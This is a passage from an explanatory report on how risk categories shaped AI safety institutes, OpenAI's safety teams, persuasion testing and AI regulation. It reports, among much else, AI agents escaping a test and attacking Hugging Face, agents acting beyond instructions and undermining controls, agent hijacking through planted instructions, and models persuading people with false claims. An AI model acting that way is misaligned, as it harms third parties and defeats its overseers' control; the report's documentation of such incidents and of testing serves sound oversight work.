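Other work continued after the renaming. Five months earlier, in January 2025, the institute had published experiments on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent by planting instructions in material it will read, such as an email. CAISI's staff then built an imitation of a Google office suite, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote a program that keeps altering its attacks until one works. The program measures how much effort it takes to hijack each model, which is more informative than a fixed set of attacks that a developer can learn to block. CAISI also uses it to compare American with Chinese models, and according to NIST the Chinese ones are much easier to hijack. The tool would have been useful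 to the old institute, but it also suits a centre that is supposed to promote American products.

In 2026 CAISI made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. These built on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Even so, companies were still cooperating voluntarily with a government tester after a change of president and the loss of the word "safety". Paul Christiano, who had helped shape the risk categories of 2023, still worked at the centre in July 2026, as head of AI safety according to Transformer.

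### A small centre loses influence

CAISI had far less money than its British counterpart. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan of $10 million, and says that the British institute had almost six times as much. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both can be right. A New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in 2026 converts £360 million into about $480 million, or $1.33 to the pound. At that rate the two comparisons come out as

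$$\frac{66 \times 1.33}{15} \approx 5.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{60 \times 1.33}{10} \approx 8.$$

The first includes the loan and uses the British budget for 2025/26, while the second excludes it and uses the 2026/27 budget.

The gap in money and the lack of legal powers both existed before either institute changed its name. CAISI's standing worsened in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer wrote in July that nobody was threatening to close CAISI but that the White House had "sidelined" it. The centre still tested models, including one central to that summer's disputes, but the results seemed to have little influence on officials'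 decisions. In the safety documents for their newest models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none.

The centre's position had not improved by the autumn. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was serving as acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress the centre's findings, while other observers thought that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

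After Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of his new AI taskforce, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, saw an attempt to present model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But a security label need not prevent publication. The British institute keeps much of its research private, yet it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it.

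### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The American centre then changed its name again but kept nearly the same mandate. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. The order defined the new term as the technologies that the law already called artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes demonstrable risks and the same three examples.

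Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and losing control of such a system is one of their oldest worries. After its second renaming, the centre did in a way turn to loss of control, as one might expect if names drive agendas. It worked with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency on ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instructions and undermine the controls on them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work.

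The new name probably did not prompt the guidance on AI incidents. The 2025 action plan had already called for it, NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and agents had broken out of several companies' tests over the summer. The guidance also follows the method used for cyber-attacks, which is to prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The American centre thus took up loss of control as a branch of cybersecurity, for which it already had partners and procedures.

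### The network and the consortium

Two groups built around the institutes also dropped "safety" from their names. One was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was founded in November 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. A trade press report from MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), was more direct about the omission. The members had compared evaluation methods from the start, and they later met in Seoul to write down good practice in evaluation. A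 government can also accept a name about measurement without agreeing with the others about what AI systems might do.

NIST's consortium of outside organisations changed more. On 29 May 2026 the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had started with more than 280 members, became the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said it would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI products. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, described the change as continuing a "trend away from safety".

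After "safety" was dropped from its name, the consortium also restarted its old group on chemical and biological security, a part of the safety agenda that had lapsed. NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, according to its question-and-answer page. By the autumn, the consortium was called the NIST SI Consortium and had a group on monitoring and containing AI agents that was not among the six announced in May.

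### Did the new names change the work?

Paulo Carvao (2025), writing a month after Lutnick's announcement, saw the new American name as marking a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. CAISI's aims support his view. In NIST's presentation, three of the centre's five focus areas concern the adoption of American AI or competition with China, and two concern security. But the change of president explains these aims better than the change of name does, because Trump's administration was making the same shift across the government and would have had the same priorities under the old name.

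The new names mostly described testing choices that the institutes had already made. Both institutes were testing for cyber, chemical and biological misuse in 2024, and TRAINS had put national security in its title seven months before Lutnick's statement. Kyle's "always" is fair if it refers to these tests, but it is misleading about the mandate, because Sunak had publicly promised work on bias and Kyle publicly ruled it out. Excluding bias did narrow the mandate, but the change came from Kyle's written instruction, which he could have issued without renaming the institute.

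Officials may also have changed the names to protect the work from political attack. The timing in Britain fits this explanation. Kyle spoke in Munich less than four weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. An institute that tests American companies' models has reason to avoid a word that the American government dislikes. Alignment research then expanded under the security label, as one would expect if the label was partly cover. But no published document shows that Kyle or Lutnick had this motive, and Lutnick's attack on "censorship and regulations" reads more like hostility to the old institute than an attempt to protect it.

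Whatever its purpose, the new name gave the American institute only limited protection. The White House dismissed Burns ten months after the change and stopped the reports after a year. Nobody can know whether the institute would have fared worse in Washington had it kept "safety" in its name. The word was less of a problem elsewhere. Canada kept an AI Safety Institute, Australia set one up, and both joined Britain's AI Security Institute in funding alignment research.

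## How did risk categories shape the safety teams of AI developers?

AI developers also divide their staff by risk category, and they can reorganise them without a minister's approval. OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had broken up a fourth, which OpenAI denied. Risk categories explain some of this history, but computing power and the backing of senior executives also explain a good deal.

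Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. By December, the company had stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed models for dangerous abilities, and Superalignment studied how to control future systems smarter than people.

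Two smaller teams at OpenAI worked on broader questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

| Team | Dates | Place in OpenAI's risk framework | Where the work went |
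|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | From 2023 | Its head oversaw some of the tests | Under a joint head of research and safety since July 2026 |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | No category of its own | Other research teams |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; closure disputed | All the categories | A separate leader for each main category |
| AGI Readiness | To October 2024 | None | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
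| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | None | Other teams |

### From a category to a job

A frontier safety framework can turn a risk category into somebody's job in four steps. Cyber misuse at OpenAI is a convenient example.

1. *The framework names the category.* OpenAI tells the public that it will watch its models' hacking ability. This alone commits the company to very little.
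2. *The category needs a threshold.* OpenAI has to say how much hacking ability is too much, and what it will do if a model reaches that point.
3. *The threshold needs a test.* Staff put each new model in a simulated network and see how far it gets.
4. *The test needs an owner.* Somebody has to build the network, replace it when models find it too easy, and decide what the result means.

Once an AI developer sets a threshold for a danger, it can't easily leave the job of testing for that danger vacant, because a release may depend on the result. People who study a danger without a threshold don't have this influence over the release schedule.

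The owner also has to interpret the threshold, which takes judgement. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether this met the framework's Critical threshold for cyber. One thought it might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied, in effect, that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked.

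### When the experts came first

A developer's existing safety staff can also shape its choice of risk category. Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment team before he became joint head of Superalignment, and most of the old team moved with him, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). One of the old team's three lines of research, training AI systems to do alignment research, became the new team's main plan.

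The founders of safety teams described the danger in terms that suited their own skills. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) calls the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invites machine learning experts to apply, even if they have never worked on alignment. It leaves misuse, economic disruption, bias and addiction to existing work elsewhere in the company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already observed in 2019 that people who worry about accidents turn to engineers.

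Preparedness may have come before its categories too. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) dates the team to October 2023, two months before OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, and reports that the team helped to develop the company's policies on testing. If so, it helped to write its own job description. (Other accounts date the team to December, when the framework came out.)

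Anthropic began working with biosecurity specialists before its September 2023 policy gave priority to bioweapons tests. Toby Shevlane and Sebastian Farquhar of Google DeepMind were the first two names on the May 2023 paper that listed nine dangerous capabilities. A year later, the company published a framework with categories for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, all of which have counterparts in the paper.

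In all these cases, experts were already working on a subject when the company made it an official category. The category probably did more to keep them employed and shape later hiring than to bring them together.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount".

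It was also not a clear amount. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If $C$ is the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, an even spread gives

$$\frac{0.20\,C}{4} = 0.05\,C \text{ per year}.$$

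Because $C$ was fixed in July 2023, the team's share would also shrink as OpenAI's total computing power grew. If that total had doubled within a year, for example, the share would have been $0.05\,C / 2\,C$, or 2.5 per cent. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute" to the problem, so it could arguably have counted computing power that the Superalignment team never used.

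Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, said it never received close to 20 per cent, however that figure was interpreted. The team was included in the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. When the team's researchers asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage of chips limited its work on more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

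Company politics may explain the shortage of computing power better than any view about risk. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other head, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, and that only Sutskever had had enough influence to win the argument over computing power. Another source disputed this, saying the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If that source is right, Sutskever's loss of influence can't be the main cause. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, blames Altman more directly, alleging that he repeatedly put aside safety commitments he had championed in public.

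In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining staff into other research teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they would continue to strengthen safety work, with much more emphasis on rigorously testing models under development than on theorizing about future ones. This fits the four steps above, because staff can test an existing model against a threshold, while nobody could yet test a superintelligence.

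In early 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team had fewer resources than announcements implied. The announcements had made it appear to be one of the best-resourced safety teams in the industry, and the shortfall became public only after the team's leaders resigned. By August, about half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune (2024).

### Teams without a threshold

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to his farewell message, reproduced in The Obsolete Newsletter, the economic research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage arranged for the Mission Alignment team to take some projects, and the other staff joined various teams. OpenAI thus began to treat AI's effects on jobs as a subject for economists rather than as part of whether the world was ready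 for AGI. The change may have improved the economic research, but a chief economist has less reason to ask whether the company should slow down.

Before he left, Brundage answered the team's central question, writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. They may have believed that they could still be ready in time, which Brundage treated as a separate question. The framework would have required safeguards before release if a test had shown that a model was dangerously good at hacking, one of the misuse categories, but it required nothing when the adviser on readiness reported that the company was not ready.

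OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 17 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved all seven of the team's employees to other teams and given their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Achiam left the company in July. The team seems closer to AGI Readiness, whose projects it took over, than to Superalignment, although Gizmodo describes it as Superalignment's apparent successor.

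Another possible reason for these closures, besides the lack of a threshold, is that each team depended heavily on one person. Each closed when that person resigned or changed jobs.

### Did OpenAI break up Preparedness?

OpenAI's Preparedness team had risk categories and thresholds, but its leadership was still unstable. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down by April 2025 to become an "intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a committee of staff called the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. A former employee complained of never being able to tell what OpenAI had promised, "if we had done it, or who was working on it".

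In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its Preparedness team. Five months later it put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and had divided its duties among senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without first asking the company. A spokesperson later told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting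 to Jain. The Next Web pointed out that the division of duties was not in dispute. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether a team still exists when separate leaders run each part of it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for exactly those three subjects, and each still had a leader, whatever happened to the team. The spokesperson named nobody for the framework's research categories, which include models that act alone for long periods, copy themselves or undermine safeguards. This doesn't show that nobody was responsible for them, because the spokesperson gave a reporter only one sentence and Glaese also led alignment research. But the attack on Hugging Face involved agents acting beyond their instructions as well as skilled hacking. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, an OpenAI representative in September attributed the year's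 incidents partly to a lack of measures for detecting misalignment and partly to models improving faster than expected.

OpenAI did more work on uncontrolled models in the autumn. Its *Safety* news page lists an article on detecting misalignment in frontier models, dated 29 October and labelled "Security", and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, dated 9 November. Like the American testing centre, OpenAI was filing at least some of this work under security, although a website label is little evidence of who did the work.

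### AI self-improvement finds an owner

*AI self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In 2023 OpenAI proposed a version of this as a safety measure. Its Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at "roughly human-level", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work out how to control still stronger systems.

By April 2025 OpenAI had made self-improvement one of its three main risk categories. Under that year's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and to keep up that pace for several months.

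Scandinaro moved to this subject after the reorganisation of July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI had named the category and set its thresholds. This order of events fits the four steps better than the order for Superalignment does. But the danger had also grown by then, because AI companies were using their models to build the next ones, so OpenAI might have given someone the job even without a category. Because of the framework, the subject at least had a name and a definition when the company was deciding what to do with the head of Preparedness.

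Testers of cyber misuse imagine an attacker outside the company, while testers of self-improvement have to measure how much faster OpenAI's own researchers are working. The researchers' managers hold the data, and the research department counts a result that brings the model closer to the threshold as a success. These are reasons to put the testers close to the researchers, who know what the models contribute, and to avoid making the same executive responsible for both the speed of research and deciding whether it has become too fast.

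### One team or many?

Brockman defended the reorganisation as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. In The Next Web's fuller version of the argument, colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget them, and the team's members may write about models they don't know well. A biologist who works beside the engineers can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix. Many companies have reorganised their computer security this way and considered it an improvement.

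One argument for a separate team is that regulators, reporters and staff can ask a named team why it approved a model, whereas a specialist inside a product group may answer to a manager who wants to launch it. A single team can also combine findings. A model with a worrying cyber result and a worrying tendency to exceed instructions could be much more dangerous than a model with only one of these problems, and two specialists in different groups might each see only one. OpenAI's specialists do share a head of safety, which should reduce that risk if she has time to compare their findings and the authority to stop a release.

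Each side could cite OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities were at or near the Critical threshold. The decision showed that the company could still restrain itself after dividing up its safety duties. But cyber had the clearest threshold and the easiest tests of any category, and a risk that spans several categories would have been a harder test of the new arrangement.

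David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the company's culture is a more basic problem than rules or organisation. He resigned in the autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He thinks a company that moves from one sprint to the next and repairs faults after release is bound to fail periodically. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

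Robinson wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. For safety teams, this would probably mean paying for both specialists among the engineers and a second group elsewhere that repeats the most important tests. The second group would be easy to cut because it would duplicate work. Before the reorganisation, Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

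## What happened to persuasion when one developer dropped it as a category and others added it?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its frontier safety framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added it to its own in September. Both companies make general-purpose chatbots, so the case comes closer than most to a controlled comparison of the effects of a risk category. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the EU published a code of practice between the two decisions that also covers manipulation.

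### OpenAI's four levels

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion it could match. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, is usually rare because it takes effort, but a model could produce persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
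| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Cheap help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Someone who could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

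OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. A high score would therefore have blocked a release, although it is hard to imagine how to test whether a model is as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's April 2025 framework demoted nuclear risk to a research category but removed persuasion. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not publish its judgment on each criterion, so outsiders have to infer which ones it thought persuasion failed.

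Plausibility is the easiest criterion for persuasion to meet, because OpenAI itself had described in 2023 how a superhuman persuader could extract secrets or interfere with democracy. Persuasion is probably also net new, even though propaganda is old, because the criterion also covers cost and scale. In 2021 nobody could hold a million separate conversations with voters at almost no cost.

Persuasion has more trouble meeting the requirement that a risk be measurable. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but OpenAI wants tests that closely track the severe harm, and nobody knows how large a shift in a test would swing an election. Biology tests have a similar weakness, as the laboratory trial with novices showed, yet OpenAI kept biology as a category. Some harms from persuasion fit the last criterion, that the harm be sudden or irreversible, better than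 others. An election result takes effect on a known date and is hard to reverse, whereas a gradual loss of trust in the news is neither sudden nor clearly beyond repair.

OpenAI mainly cites severity, which it measures by deaths, injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election would count as severe only if it led to something like a war or a financial crash. Persuasion would have qualified under the broader definition of Shevlane and colleagues, which also counted political disruption. OpenAI's definition of harm thus seems to have mattered more than any finding about what its models could do.

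The subject did not disappear from the company. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company assigned it to three other places:

- the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which bar the use of its products to manipulate political views
- restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations

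OpenAI also supported state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-made content. These measures mostly address how people use a model once they have it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release.

### Objections to the removal

Several of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted thought the timing was bad. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called it a mistake to make the change while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk just as their models approached it. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, argued that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children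 or people under authoritarian governments. Kamala Harris had broadened the word "existential" in the same way during the Bletchley summit.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered OpenAI's reasoning more directly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but did not think this excused the developer. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model about the argument, and its response called the case "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

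An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion is indeed ambiguous. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that chatbots could talk people into questioning conspiracy theories, which most people would call a benefit. But a model's knowledge of biology can also help make a vaccine, so a mixture of good and bad uses can't be enough to exclude a category.

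### Google's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind (2024) left persuasion out of its first framework. On 22 September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

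Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) labels this threshold "exploratory", but staff would still have to write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get it through an internal review before releasing a model that reached the threshold. Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft at the same level as one that crosses its biological or cyber threshold.

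Google said it did not recommend stronger protection because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Similar considerations were behind OpenAI's last criterion and its argument about societal solutions, but OpenAI used them to decide whether the danger belonged in its framework at all, while Google used them to decide how much security it deserved.

The EU then brought the category back to OpenAI through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to comply with the code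 and with California law.

OpenAI's governance framework covers the restored category, manipulation, in much less detail than the others. It has three tiers each for cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three dangers, but describes its approach to manipulation as still at an early stage. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Although the law restored the category in name, the framework has nothing like the four levels of 2023 for it.

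### What the experiments found

Britain's AI Security Institute and its academic partners have run the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which they published in *Science*. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models, and measured how far their opinions shifted compared with a control group's.

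Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Larger models did better, but only by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

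The most effective instruction, to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

One result supports OpenAI's view that a developer can't solve the problem alone. The researchers took a small open model that could run on a laptop and added a second program, which picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of an older version of GPT-4o. Testing GPT-4o before release would not stop someone from building such a system at home.

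Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy question by text with a human or an AI system, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI system about a topic unrelated to politics.

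| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 people | 4.7 points |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 87 people | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 people | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 people | 9.7 points |
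| AI systems | 6 models | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement after coaching was too small to be statistically significant.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser:

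$$\frac{21.3}{6.6} \approx 3.2$$

Much of AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its writing. The models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

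The effects also faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. The conversations were typed exchanges between strangers, with paid volunteers who stayed for about ten minutes or more, so a campaign that sends unwanted messages to busy voters would probably achieve less.

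These results strengthen the case that AI persuasion is measurable and net new. They don't settle whether it meets OpenAI's severity criterion, because a 13-point shift on an opinion scale is far less severe than thousands of deaths. The fading of the effect somewhat supports the view that the harm is reversible, except when people make a decision, such as how to vote, soon after the conversation.

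### Which developers test for it?

Google did the most to develop tests for its category. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies used simulated investments and a choice of dietary supplements as high-stakes decisions, and measured both whether a model changed people's minds and how often it tried manipulative tactics. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, and the models were least effective on health. Google used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers manipulation alongside the biological and cyber domains.

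Elon Musk's company xAI also has the category, but used a much simpler test. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from MakeMeSay, a game OpenAI had used in its own safety tests. One model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a secret codeword, and no human takes part. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model that does badly at such a simple game poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

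Grok 4.20 was one of the six models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Their pooled result makes a codeword game look like a poor substitute for testing on people, though it doesn't prove that Grok alone would have beaten the debaters.

| Framework | Threshold for manipulation | Test before release | What a bad result would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None since April 2025 | Discontinued, according to Goldman and Kahn | Nothing |
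| OpenAI's governance framework | No tiers | OpenAI prefers monitoring after release | No fixed response |
| Google's framework | One, exploratory | Studies with human participants | A safety case and a review |
| xAI's system card | None given | MakeMeSay | None given |

### How much did the category matter?

Removing the category changed what OpenAI did before a release, because it no longer had a persuasion threshold to test against. At Google, it is less clear whether the category shaped the research or the research led to the category. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new threshold built on the company's earlier research into manipulation, so Google had the experts before it had the category, as was often the case in safety teams. The EU code may also have pushed Google to formalise work it was already doing. Comparing two companies is not enough to separate these influences.

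There is also no good evidence that the category made models safer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, followed up a test of whether models would try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and other extreme positions. GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse, the opposite of what one would expect if adding the category made models safer. However, the test measured models' willingness to try, whereas Google's threshold is about their ability to persuade.

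OpenAI's models were still tested for persuasion after the company dropped the category. This was because the British institute had a research area for human influence and included two OpenAI models in the 2026 experiments. As a group, the AI systems were far more persuasive than random members of the public, the comparison OpenAI had once used to define medium risk. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI staff would have had to decide whether such a result meant high risk and blocked a release. By 2026, the Preparedness Framework no longer required that decision.

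## What difference did it make whether law sorted AI by use or by model?

Lawmakers have two main ways to decide which AI to regulate. Under a *use-based* law, duties depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring or lending, and fall mainly on the companies that sell or use it for that purpose. Under a *model-based* law, duties depend on what a model can do or how much computation its training took, and fall on the developer. The EU's AI Act combines the two, while American states have tended to pick one for each law. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the Act's main use-based duties, but its model-based duties became enforceable on time.

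### One hiring tool under both designs

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to a supermarket chain. The tool runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. After a year, the chain notices that it is interviewing far fewer people with foreign names, although they are as well qualified as the other applicants.

Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The software firm, as the *provider* of the tool, must examine its data for bias, so it has a duty to look for this fault even though nobody intended it. It must also document how the tool works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The supermarket, as the *deployer*, must put a competent person in charge of the tool and tell applicants that it is being used.

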